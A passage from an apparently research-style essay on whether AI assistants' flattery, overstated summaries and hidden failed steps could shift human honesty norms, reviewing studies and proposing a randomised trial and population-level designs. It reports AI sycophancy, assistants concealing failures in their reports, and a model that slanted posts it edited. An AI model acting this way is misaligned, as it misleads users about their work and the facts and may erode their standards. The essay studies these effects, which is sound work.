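The characters in *New Dawn* were invented, but they influenced what listeners thought about real Rwandans. A source can therefore change perceived norms without being a real person, although it may need to resemble one. The drama gave its characters the proverbs, songs and daily routines of rural Rwanda. An assistant resembles a person in that it writes like a colleague, but it usually says that it is an AI.

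The experiment's main weakness as a precedent is that Rwandans tend to listen to the radio together. Paluck found signs that group discussion contributed to the effects, but she didn't vary whether people discussed the drama. Listeners may have learned the norm partly from their neighbours' reactions. A user who reads an assistant's compliments alone doesn't see anyone else's reaction.

### Asking the same questions for decades

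Researchers track whether a population's standards are changing by putting the same questions to new samples every few years. The World Values Survey asks, for example, whether it can ever be justifiable to claim government benefits without being entitled to them. According to figures Ajzenman cites, 52% of Mexicans said "never" in 1981, but only 33% did in 2012. In Japan, the share barely changed, from 61% to 59%.

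Standards of honesty can therefore loosen a great deal within a generation for reasons unrelated to AI, and in one country but not another. If they loosened over the next decade, that would be weak evidence that AI assistants were the cause, unless the change was larger where people used assistants more. Even then, the heaviest users might differ from other people in other ways.

The questions are also too coarse to detect norm drift early. Most concern offences such as tax evasion and bribery. Some waves of the survey and of its European counterpart asked about lying in one's own interest, which is closer to small dishonesties, but someone could keep condemning such lying while flattering colleagues every day. The questions mostly concern people's own standards, so they would miss a change in how widespread people think dishonesty is.

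Eriksson and colleagues (2025) studied smaller matters in *Everyday Norms Have Become More Permissive over Time and Vary across Cultures*. They asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate 15 behaviours were in 10 situations, such as laughing at a funeral or flirting at work. For 26 of these societies, they could compare the answers with those from a study 20 years earlier.

Norms had become more permissive overall, but stricter for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. None of the 15 behaviours was a form of lying, so it isn't known whether norms about small dishonesty loosened or tightened. If people regard an inflated report as inconsiderate to those who rely on it, such reports may have become less acceptable.

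Two surveys 20 years apart also can't show when a change happened. The second ran from July 2023 to May 2024, after ChatGPT's release, but most of the time between the surveys came before that release. The samples weren't representative either, since more than half of the second survey's respondents were students. The second survey's most useful feature for studying norm drift is its separate questions about how common and how appropriate each behaviour was.

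### Why not just ask whether honesty has declined?

Simply asking people whether others have become less honest since assistants arrived would not tell us whether they have. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) found in *The Illusion of Moral Decline* that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and that people have believed this for at least 70 years. But when surveys asked about the present, for example whether others had treated them with respect the day before, the answers hardly changed over the decades. If morality had been declining all that time, these reports should have become worse.

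Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the illusion by two well-known biases. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, so the present looks bad. Their bad memories also fade faster than their good ones, so the past looks better than it was. As this explanation predicts, the impression of decline weakens, disappears or reverses when people are asked about people they know well or about the time before they were born.

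If a 2030 survey asked whether AI had made people less honest, respondents would therefore probably say yes, whether or not it had. Researchers can avoid relying on memory by asking about the present in every wave and comparing the answers across waves.

Questions about honesty in general can miss norm drift. If people get used to exaggeration, they may stop counting it as dishonest and describe their colleagues as just as honest as before, even though the colleagues exaggerate more. Steady answers could therefore mean that nothing has changed, or that conduct and standards have declined together. Questions about specific acts, such as leaving a failed step out of a report, are less prone to this problem. Mastroianni and Gilbert's evidence that morality has held steady is open to the same doubt where it rests on general impressions.

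### ChatGPT's words in human speech

The best evidence that many people carry something from AI models into their conversations with each other concerns vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT greatly overused certain words, above all "delve". When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 presentations from machine-learning conferences. They found that words typical of AI models, such as "significant", had become more common in the abstracts and the talks. But speakers often write their talks in advance, and an AI model may have helped them do so.

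Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, dealt with this by studying unscripted podcasts. They have since extended the study to April 2026. They kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking, and trained a program on human ratings to remove those that sounded scripted. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk.

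They then had to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. For this they used a synthetic control, a forecast built from things that the event shouldn't have affected:

1. They set aside the words closest in meaning to "delve", because people might use these less as they used "delve" more.
2. From words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, they picked the 100 whose use had followed the most similar path to that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release.
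3. They combined these words into a weighted average that matched "delve" as closely as possible before the release.
4. They took the average's later course as the forecast and measured how far "delve" departed from it.

The table shows how the share of episodes containing "delve" compared with the forecast.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Most recent months |
|---|---|---|
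| Science and technology | 44% above | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample not limited to one category | 9% above | 35% below |

The 44% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 63%. Yakura and colleagues made the same kind of forecast for each of the 100 comparison words, and none departed from its forecast as much as "delve" did. The evidence outside science and technology is weaker, and sports podcasts showed a slight fall.

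Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common than forecast after its release, 13 of them clearly so. The other eight became less common than forecast, two of them clearly. The researchers repeated the test using 28 earlier dates as the supposed release date and found no such rise for any of them.

"Delve" probably fell because people had learned to recognise it as a mark of AI writing and avoided it. Newer models also use it much less, but that alone would explain a return to speakers' old habits, not a fall below the forecast. People could have picked up the avoidance from newer models, since GPT-5 uses the word less than people do, but other words that ChatGPT avoids didn't become rarer in speech. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which are less notorious, have stayed above their forecasts. If flattery follows the same course, people will copy it from assistants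 at first and avoid it only later.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one word of a pair, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's words 58% of the time and the alternatives 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

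The researchers say this is similar to the effect people have on each other's vocabulary in conversation. That would put an assistant's source weight for words near one, but the comparison relies on other studies because nobody in this experiment played with a human partner.

### Why a word is weaker evidence than a norm

People have no reason to resist picking up a word like "delve" or saying "mug" instead of "cup", since doing so breaks no rule and the listener is told the same thing. To pick up a norm of exaggeration, the fundraiser would have to say more than her evidence supports. She has reasons to resist that, because she may think it wrong and a donor may object.

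People can also copy a word without forming any belief about who else uses it or approves of it. The rise of "delve" therefore shows that habits can pass from AI to people, but not that people treat AI as evidence of what other people do. The podcasts can't show that the speakers got the word directly from ChatGPT, because some may have picked it up from each other or from articles that ChatGPT had helped to write.

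The difference is smaller for words that show how certain a claim is, such as the "may" that the fundraiser might drop after reading many confident summaries. The experiment shows that people can absorb an AI's wording without noticing, which makes this more plausible. But a dropped "may" is much harder to study than "delve", because researchers need the speaker's sources as well as word counts.

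### What a study of assistants could borrow

Each method solves a problem that a study of assistants would also face, and each needs conditions that may be hard to meet.

| Method | What it could lend | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers of firms (Dimmock and colleagues) | A comparison between offices of the same employer | Offices that adopt an assistant at different times for reasons unrelated to honesty |
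| Dated scandals (Ajzenman; Gulino and Masera) | Records of conduct from before and after a known date | A sudden change in how an assistant behaves, and frequent measurements in case the effect is brief |
| Different teachers for each subject (Lavy and Shayo) | A comparison of the same person under different influences | Users who have a flattering assistant for some tasks and a frank one for others |
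| Die rolls in many countries (Gächter and Schulz) | A way to tell bending a rule from outright lying | Repeated tests of the same populations |
| Radio drama (Paluck) | Separate measures of perceived norms, personal beliefs and conduct | A control assistant that people enjoy as much |
| Repeated surveys (Eriksson and colleagues) | Identical questions about how common and how appropriate an act is | Questions about small dishonesties, starting before norms have moved |
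| Comparison words (Yakura and colleagues) | A forecast built from habits that the assistant shouldn't affect | A record of what speakers or writers knew, so that a change in wording can count as dishonest |

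## A long randomised study that could test the claim

None of the multi-week studies asked whether people's norms of honesty had changed. The study proposed here, which nobody has run, would do so over six to twelve months. Researchers would recruit office workers who all use the same popular assistant on most working days, and assign them by chance to one of three groups:

- The usual group would keep using the assistant as its developer supplies it.
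- The honest group would use an equally warm version built on the same model. It would give no unearned praise, keep the "may" in "may help" and report every step that failed.
- A smaller third group would give up AI assistants.

The study mainly compares the usual and honest groups, but this comparison can't show which of the two has changed. In the earlier model of source weight, suppose a user believes that 30% of people's conduct is dishonest in small ways, and this belief is worth 100 observations. She reads ten replies a day for six months, and each counts as a tenth of an observation of a person. Her estimate rises to 43% if she notices dishonesty in half the replies, and falls to 11% if the assistant is never dishonest. More than half of this 32-point gap comes from the honest assistant improving her view of people. The third group would help to show the direction of the change.

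Researchers can run a no-assistant group, at least briefly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid ChatGPT users $40 a week to go without AI assistants for two weeks, while a browser extension blocked 36 services. Of those who finished, 81% complied fully. At $40 a week, six months would cost $1,040 a person, and many employers wouldn't let their staff go without assistants for that long.

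Going without an assistant also changes more than exposure to dishonesty. Zhao and colleagues' participants met more people in person, and some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Someone who does that for six months sees more of how people behave, which could change her beliefs about them however honest her assistant used to be. Comparisons with the third group therefore provide weaker evidence than the comparison between the two assistants.

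### Why more honest and not less

In the proposed design, nobody gets a less honest assistant than the one they already use. Giving some people a more dishonest one would be the most direct test, but an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse it. Cheng and colleagues' participants were less willing to repair a conflict after reading a single flattering reply, and this test would expose people to such treatment for months. Some participants would send out weak drafts or act on overstated health findings.

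The honest version could still do some harm, because frank feedback hurts and some people turn to assistants when they are upset. Participants would need an easy way to switch back.

Participants would also have to agree to take part without knowing the full purpose, because they might start looking for flattery if the consent form mentioned it. Researchers could state on the form that they may have altered the assistant's replies and will explain why at the end. After their study of personalised chatbots, Akbulut and colleagues told participants that the AI's behaviour did not reflect how companies design commercial systems. In this study, the usual group would need to be told almost the opposite, that the flattery they received is how the commercial product behaves.

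The ethical design may be less likely to detect an effect than the unethical one. Students in Bicchieri and colleagues' charity experiment followed bad examples more readily than good ones, and advice to be honest had no detectable effect in Leib and colleagues' experiment. If assistants have already loosened a user's standards, six months with an honest one may not restore them. Researchers could partly address this by including people who are about to start their first office job and have seldom used an assistant. The usual version might still change these people's standards, and those given the honest version would avoid exposure to its small dishonesties.

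### Keeping warmth constant

If the honest assistant were also colder, its users might become curt with colleagues, use it less or leave the study. Any difference between the groups could then come from the assistant's tone rather than its honesty.

Tone and honesty are hard to change separately. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to write more warmly. The models' error rates rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. Training three of the models on cold versions of the same replies did not cause a comparable rise in errors.

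Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They found that training models on similar conversations without changing the tone reduced reliability about as much, and they mainly blame the mismatch between those conversations and the test questions. Only one of their three models was also in the first study, and they trained on about ten times as many conversations, so both teams may be right about the versions they trained. Under either explanation, retraining an assistant's manner can accidentally alter its accuracy, which is enough for the proposed study.

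Written instructions alone would probably not make the assistant honest enough. Shi and colleagues tried eight prompts on two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. On a test of agreement with users' views, even the best prompt left GPT-4o-mini giving sycophantic answers 89% of the time and Llama 77%. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but Naveed and Fain's instruction to GPT-5.4-mini removed only part of the extra praise it gave to a user's own work.

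A second model could instead check each reply before the user sees it, comparing factual claims with the source or the task log and removing praise that the work doesn't support. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the three-week flattery study, used a neutral assistant made in a similar way. It tested the versions beforehand, had a model judge samples of the conversations, and asked participants how much their assistant had validated or challenged them.

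Outside raters could check whether the two versions are equally warm by comparing their replies to good work, which both ought to praise. Users' own ratings would be a poor check because people seem to experience agreement itself as warmth. In a shorter experiment from the same project, the flattering and neutral assistants had identical instructions on tone, but people rated the flattering one higher for emotional support (d = 0.54).

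There is some evidence that style and flattery have separate effects. When Cheng and colleagues varied both, flattery lowered people's willingness to repair a conflict by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, while a humanlike style had no significant effect. Their effects on trust are harder to separate. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people use a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and either changed its position to suit them or kept to it. Changing position made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and trustworthy, but made the neutral one seem more so. A study of warm assistants therefore might not predict the effect of a dry one that also tells users what they want to hear.

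### Measuring what people believe about others

Researchers could measure how common participants think small dishonesty is by paying them for accurate guesses, which requires knowing the true rates. Before the main study, a separate panel of about 1,000 office workers would give feedback on a weak draft, summarise a cautious finding and report on a job that had partly failed. Participants would later guess what percentage of the panel inflated their praise, dropped the "may" from the finding or hid the failure, and would earn a bonus for each guess within five percentage points of the true figure.

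They would make separate guesses about 1,000 replies from popular assistants, which would show whether they had noticed any difference between the versions.

Beliefs about what others approve of have to be measured differently, because there is no record of approval to count. Krupka and Weber (2013) introduced the usual method in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*. A participant reads about an act, such as a colleague writing "Merge complete" when he knows duplicates remain, and rates it on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. She earns a bonus if her rating matches the one other participants chose most often. She can't talk to them, so her best strategy is to report how appropriate she thinks most people consider the act.

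Paying people to match others' ratings helps with a problem in Leib and colleagues' experiment, where people who had just lied had a motive to call lying normal. Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026), in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, tested the method on 5,114 people in three studies. In one, people typed strings of characters and learned whether they had done better or worse than someone else. They then rated how appropriate it would be to give the better performer a bonus. When matching earned nothing, those who stood to lose the bonus rated this rule as less appropriate than those who stood to gain it. When matching earned £1, the gap disappeared. The bias was small, though, and an earlier round with 484 people had not detected it.

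The method has known faults:

- Many people misunderstand it. Only 57% to 60% of Fallucchi and colleagues' participants correctly said that their task was to match others rather than give their own opinion. Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, found that about half got this wrong at first. Participants in a long study could practise until they understood.
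- People may match each other by using some other obvious cue. Fallucchi and colleagues planted a sentence saying that people consider it very appropriate to ignore beggars, and payment didn't make participants any more likely to follow it. But *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms* (2020) found the method robust only where people have clear expectations about what is appropriate. They may not have any about changing "may help" to "helps".
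- It may understate differences. Huffman and colleagues compared ratings of keeping money that one could have given away with ratings of taking the same amount from someone. Every method showed that people thought taking was worse, but this one showed the smallest gap.

*On the robustness of social norm elicitation* (König-Kersting, 2024) found that making the payment more or less prominent didn't change the pattern of answers among more than 1,200 people, so the exact wording of the instructions probably matters little.

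The risk of understating differences matters most here, because norm drift is likely to be small. The proposed study could use a two-stage version, in which a panel rates each act without any bonus and participants then earn money for guessing the panel's most common rating. Huffman and colleagues also tested this version, and people misunderstood it less often. It also gives both groups the same fixed target. If participants instead tried to match each other, their target might drift during the study. Participants would separately say how wrong they personally think each act is, without payment, since nobody can check that answer.

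All these questions would also cover norms that have little to do with assistants, such as queueing or returning a lost wallet. If the usual group also became more tolerant of queue-jumping, the cause would probably be something broader than flattery, such as a lower opinion of people in general or a different way of using the rating scales.

### Measuring honesty towards people

The die-roll task is the easiest measure of honesty to add. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (*Lies in Disguise*, 2008) designed it so that nobody can catch an individual cheating, which gives participants less reason to behave as they think the researchers want.

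The task may be a poor test of norm drift. In *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016), participants imagined the results of a similar experiment. This shifted their paid guesses about how often others claimed the higher payoff by more than 20 percentage points, but didn't significantly change their own reports. If people who think lying is common don't lie more, one of the later steps in norm drift fails, at least for this kind of lie. Seeing another player's lie, as Goerg and colleagues' participants did, may have a stronger effect than imagining dishonesty.

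Reports in such tasks are also very stable. Abeler and colleagues combined data from 90 papers covering more than 44,000 participants and found that people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If an ordinary die pays one unit per point, that means an average report of about 4.1, compared with 3.5 if everyone were honest. The average hardly changed when the stakes rose 500-fold or when people repeated the task many times.

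Researchers disagree about how well the task predicts conduct elsewhere. Leib and colleagues cite studies in which people who reported higher rolls were also more likely to dodge fares or miss work without a reason. But Albertazzi (2021), in *Individual cheating in the lab*, found that a different laboratory measure of cheating did not correlate with whether the same people later misreported their earnings. A study of small routine dishonesty should therefore measure it directly, with three tasks that participants do without any assistant.

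The first is feedback on a weak draft. A real writer who has agreed to receive comments from strangers supplies an early draft that experts have judged to be poor. The participant gives one rating that the writer will see and one that only the researchers will see, as in Tey and colleagues' caption experiment. The difference between the two ratings measures how much she flatters the writer. Her private rating might also rise over the months as she gets used to inflated praise. The difference between her ratings would not reveal this, but comparing her private rating with the experts' score would.

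For the second task, the participant reads a short study that finds school breakfasts may help attendance, then describes the result for a newsletter. Coders who don't know which group she is in record whether she keeps the "may". She then answers a question that checks whether she understood that the finding was uncertain, because otherwise the coders couldn't tell dishonesty from careless reading.

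In the third task, the participant reports on flawed work. She merges two contact lists with a tool that leaves some duplicates and displays a warning about them, then writes a message to the person who will use the list. Fixing the duplicates would take another ten minutes without extra pay, so she has a reason not to mention them. The tool logs whether she opened the warning, and failing to mention the duplicates counts as hiding them only if she did.

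Participants know that researchers set these tasks, so they may behave better than usual. To get some evidence from ordinary work, the study could, with everyone's consent, ask a coworker who doesn't know which version the participant uses. Each month, he would say whether the participant had pointed out a problem with his work, and whether she had told him about any mistakes of her own. His answers would be imprecise, because he wouldn't know about mistakes she hid.

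### How many people the study needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is then approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the effect, and d is the effect size. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed.

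Measuring participants at the start as well as the end reduces the number the study needs, because the researchers no longer have to treat lasting differences between individuals as noise. If the two measurements have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first multiplies the required number of participants by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.6, the study needs 36% fewer people.

| What the study should detect | People needed in each group |
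|---|---|
| d = 0.1 | 1,570 |
| d = 0.1, with a baseline correlated 0.6 | 1,000 |
| d = 0.1, testing four main outcomes with a stricter threshold for each | 2,230 |
| d = 0.1, assigning whole teams of ten | 2,270 |
| d = 0.05 | 6,270 |
| d = 0.05, with a baseline correlated 0.6 | 4,010 |
| A change of 0.1 points in die-roll reports (standard deviation 1.5) | 3,530 |

The row for four outcomes divides the 5% risk of a false alarm equally among them. The row for whole teams assumes that people in the same team are slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.05. Assigning whole teams requires more participants, but it lets colleagues influence each other, and much of norm drift could happen that way.

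About 1,570 people per group should be more than enough to detect a difference in beliefs about how common small dishonesty is. If guesses have a standard deviation of 25 points, a d of 0.1 is 2.5 points. Under the earlier assumptions, the two groups would differ by that much after six months even if each reply counted only 0.003 times as much as an observation of a person. If the researchers found no difference, they could rule out all but a tiny source weight, provided the participants had noticed that one assistant was less honest.

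Changes in people's own standards will be harder to detect. The earlier estimate, based on Deutchman and colleagues' results, is that a 10-point rise in how common someone thinks an act is shifts their own moral rating of it by about 1 point at most. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a 1-point shift is an effect size (d) of 0.05, and the study would need thousands of people in each group to detect it.

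The die-roll figure also corresponds to quite a large change in behaviour. To raise the average report by 0.1 points, about one person in 25 would have to switch from complete honesty to always claiming a six. A baseline measurement won't help much with a single roll, because most of the variation is luck. Averaging several rolls per person would reduce that variation. If half the variance comes from luck, ten rolls would lower the required sample from 3,530 people to about 1,940. But someone who claims ten sixes in a row has plainly lied, so repeated rolls reduce the privacy that makes the task useful.

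### Dropout, other assistants and guessing the purpose

Many people will drop out of a study that lasts a year. In Zhao and colleagues' much shorter study, 14% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks failed to complete the final survey, as did 26% of the comparison group, who gave it up for one day. The one-day break was meant to make the groups more alike and so reduce this sort of gap. It may not have done so because the bonus for complying was $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group.

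A gap of this size could produce a false result. Suppose an extra 10% of the honest group leave because they dislike frank feedback, and these people flatter others one standard deviation more than those who stay. The remaining members would then appear 0.1 standard deviations less prone to flattery, which is the whole effect the study is designed to detect. Researchers should pay the usual and honest groups equally, keep surveying people who stop using their assigned assistant, and report how the results would change if those who left differed from those who stayed.

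Participants may also use other assistants. If a fifth of the honest group's exposure comes from ordinary assistants, the difference between the groups might shrink to about 80% of its full size. The study would then need 56% more people, which cancels the reduction in sample size from the baseline measurement. With 30% dropout as well, it would have to recruit about 2,240 people per group to detect a d of 0.1.

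Blocking websites won't fully prevent this, because many office programs now have built-in assistants. Zhao and colleagues' extension could detect ChatGPT conversations on a participant's other devices, but they had to rely on self-reports for other services on those devices. Self-reports can mislead, as they may have done two weeks after the experiment, when people who had gone without AI said they were using it less than the comparison group, but logs from the participants who shared them showed no significant difference. The proposed study should log use wherever participants agree to it.

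The usual assistant will probably change during the year, as its developer releases new versions. Researchers could send both assistants in the study the same few hundred test requests every week and record how often each one flatters, overstates and hides errors. If an update makes the usual assistant much more honest, the rest of the study will test very little.

Participants who guess the study's purpose may behave more honestly to please the researchers, and an assistant that keeps admitting its failures gives the honest group a strong hint. To make the purpose harder to guess, researchers could mix the questions about honesty with others about queueing, noise and punctuality, and send the drafts and contact lists weeks before or after any survey. A random half of participants could do the conduct tasks before the questions about norms, and the rest afterwards. Only a random subset would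 answer the questions about norms midway through, to avoid training everyone to notice flattery. At the end, researchers would ask participants what they thought the study was about and check whether those who guessed correctly account for the result.

The researchers should measure beliefs and conduct again three and six months after the assigned versions end. By then, most of the honest group will have gone back to an ordinary assistant. If the groups still differ, the assistants probably had a lasting effect. If the difference disappears within weeks, people were adjusting to their recent experience, as the Italian shoppers seem to have done after a scandal.

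### What the results would mean

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that studies like this specify what would count as an adverse change. The researchers should publish that before the first participant starts, along with the smallest effect they would consider important. If they choose d = 0.1 and have full data on 1,570 people in each group, an estimate of zero would have a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, which would be precise enough to count against the claim.

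In the table, "more" and "less" compare the usual group with the honest group. Views on queueing are the same in both groups unless the table shows a difference.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The usual group thinks small dishonesty is more common among assistants and among people, finds it more acceptable, and is less honest in the conduct tasks | Strong support for the whole claim, especially if the usual group has also become less honest than the group without an assistant |
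| The usual group thinks assistants are less honest, but the groups have the same beliefs about people, the same standards and the same conduct, within narrow margins of error | Evidence against the claim: users noticed the dishonesty and did not apply it to people. The evidence is strongest if the same holds for newcomers to office work |
| The groups don't differ on anything, including their beliefs about assistants | Users didn't notice the difference between the versions, or it was too small. There is no sign of drift by any route, but the study hasn't tested learning from dishonesty that users notice |
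| The usual group thinks small dishonesty is more common among people, but standards and conduct are the same | Users treat assistants as evidence about people, but the change stops at beliefs, or its effect on conduct is too small or slow to detect |
| The usual group is less honest in the conduct tasks, but beliefs and standards are the same | Habit, or a changed sense of what ordinary praise and ordinary summaries sound like |
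| The honest group has become more honest, while the usual group and the group without an assistant have not changed | Honest assistants can improve conduct, but there is no sign that ordinary ones are making it worse |
| The usual group is less tolerant of flattery and more honest with people | The opposite of the claim: seeing flattery from a machine puts people off it |
| The usual group is more tolerant of small dishonesty and of queue-jumping | A general change in outlook or in how people answer surveys, which the study can't attribute to the assistant's dishonesty |

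## How drift in a whole population could be detected

The randomised study would show how an assistant affects its users. If the study assigned assistants to individuals, it would miss most of the change that colleagues pass on to each other, so researchers also have to look for drift in whole workplaces, regions or countries.

### How small effects could add up

A simple model gives a sense of how much people's influence on each other could matter. Each month, everyone updates their belief about how often people are dishonest in small ways. The new belief is a mix of the view they started with (weight h), the current average among other people (weight 1 − h − m) and the assistant's rate of dishonesty, q (weight m). If x₀ is the average at the start and x is the average now, then:

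next month's average = h·x₀ + (1 − h − m)·x + m·q

The average stops changing when it reaches:

(h·x₀ + m·q) / (h + m)

Suppose people start at 30%, assistants are dishonest in 50% of replies, and the assistant has a weight of 0.01. The average settles near 31% if people hold firmly to their original views (h = 0.2) and near 37% if they hold them loosely (h = 0.02). In both cases, the assistant raises the average by 0.2 percentage points in the first month. The rest of the increase comes from people passing the change on to each other.

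| Rise in the average belief | h = 0.2 | h = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| After a month | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| After a year | 0.9 points | 2.0 points |
| After five years | 1.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Eventually | 1.0 points | 6.7 points |

The population that drifts furthest also takes longest to settle, so the two populations would be indistinguishable in a survey taken in the first few months. An assistant that is more honest than people lowers the average in the same way. If assistants were dishonest in only 10% of replies, the loosely anchored population would settle near 23%.

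This is a simplified version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each person has a private view that never changes and an expressed opinion that depends partly on other people's (*Opinion Dynamics*, 2025). In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) extended the model to include an AI that edits what people post online. They first asked nine language models to improve posts on contested topics without changing their meaning. One of these, Google's gemma-3-12b-it, made posts more favourable to every topic except atheism.

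Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, some of whom let this model edit their posts. The average opinion moved in the AI's direction even though the other users posted their own words. With 60% of users relying on the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the average change the AI made to people's initial opinions. The researchers compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes. The multiplier depends on how stubborn the simulated people are, and nobody has measured how stubborn real people are about honesty.

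The simple model also leaves out the step from belief to conduct, which could remove nearly all of the amplification. People mostly see what others do, so a change in belief spreads only if it changes conduct. If someone's own dishonesty rises by just a tenth of a point for every point by which her belief rises, the average belief in the loosely anchored population would rise by about 0.2 points in the long run instead of 6.7. Deutchman and colleagues' results on people's intentions suggest that a tenth is realistic. The larger figures would be right only if people copied each other's conduct much more closely than this, or told each other that everybody does it.

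The model assumes that people's original views last forever. In a real office, people retire, and newcomers base their first impressions partly on what they find there. If each generation started from the current average, and people's behavior changed along with their beliefs, the average could gradually reach the assistants' own rate over several decades.

### Steady pull and sudden change

In this model, a slightly stronger pull produces a slightly larger drift, and the average returns to its starting point if people stop using assistants. Actual norms may shift less smoothly, as the sudden changes in Lindstrom and colleagues' simulations suggest.

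*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) showed that small groups of real people can behave this way. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants worked in random pairs and tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people instructed to use the same alternative name every time, whatever their partners did.

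When this committed minority made up less than 25% of a group, on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. When it made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of them switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which each person remembers roughly the last dozen rounds and picks the name most likely to match. They stress that the 25% threshold isn't universal. It is higher if people have longer memories, for example, but stays well below half.

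An assistant resembles the committed minority because it doesn't adjust its praise to fit in at an office. But participants in the experiment thought they were dealing with other participants, and they had no reason to prefer one name to another. Someone who hides a failed merge benefits whatever her colleagues do, so matching them matters less to her.

Praise is closer to the naming game. If everyone in an office calls good work "excellent", a manager who calls it "good" will seem to be criticising it, so he has a reason to use the same scale. Once an office has switched to the inflated scale, the same reason would keep it there even if assistants became more restrained, whereas the change in the simple model would not last.

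National averages are a poor way to detect this kind of change. If acceptance of small dishonesties rose from 30% to 80% in 5% of workplaces and stayed the same in the rest, the average would rise by 2.5 points, just as it would if acceptance rose by 2.5 points in every workplace. Researchers therefore need to survey enough people in each workplace to tell the two cases apart. They also shouldn't assume that a slow change will stay slow.

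### Comparing places that adopt assistants at different times

The standard way to separate an assistant's effect from everything else that changes is called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed one over the same period:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Suppose an employer gives an assistant to its northern offices now and to its southern offices two years later. Researchers check a sample of staff reports against task logs and count how many leave out a failure the writer knew about. (These figures are invented.)

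| | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern offices, with the assistant | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| Southern offices, without it | 22% | 25% | +3 points |

The estimated effect is 3 points. Looking only at the northern offices would give 6, but that figure includes a rise that also happened elsewhere and so can't be attributed to the assistant. Comparing the two groups only at the end would give 1, because the northern offices started out better.

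With many offices and several dates, researchers estimate the same thing with an equation:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the share of misleading reports in office i at time t. The term αᵢ covers anything lasting about the office, such as a strict manager, and λₜ covers anything that affects all offices at once, such as a recession. Dᵢₜ is 1 when the office has the assistant and 0 when it doesn't, so β is the assistant's effect. The error term εᵢₜ is whatever remains.

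The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. Nobody can check this directly, but earlier data can show whether the groups were already changing at different rates. If misleading reports had already been rising 2 points a year faster in the north, the assistant would probably account for only 1 of the 3 points. Researchers would also need about 63 offices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect, if the changes in individual offices had a standard deviation of 6 points.

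Drift is hard to detect mainly because people who don't use assistants learn from people who do. In the simple model, if half of an office's staff use an assistant, everyone deals equally with everyone else, and h is 0.02, the average belief eventually rises from 30% to 34%. Users end up at 34.1% and non-users at 33.9%. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a gap of 0.16 points and conclude that assistants had hardly any effect, although they had raised everyone's estimate by about 4 points.

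Researchers therefore have to compare groups that have little contact, such as separate workplaces, schools or regions. Even these groups influence each other. If the southern offices picked up 1 of their 3 points from emails and visits from the north, the true effect would be 4 points. Regions that are further apart influence each other less, but they also differ more in their economies, politics and schools, which makes it harder to believe that they would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

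### Events that have already happened

Several past events look like natural experiments. The best known is the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT much more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Late on 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began withdrawing the update, which took about 24 hours.

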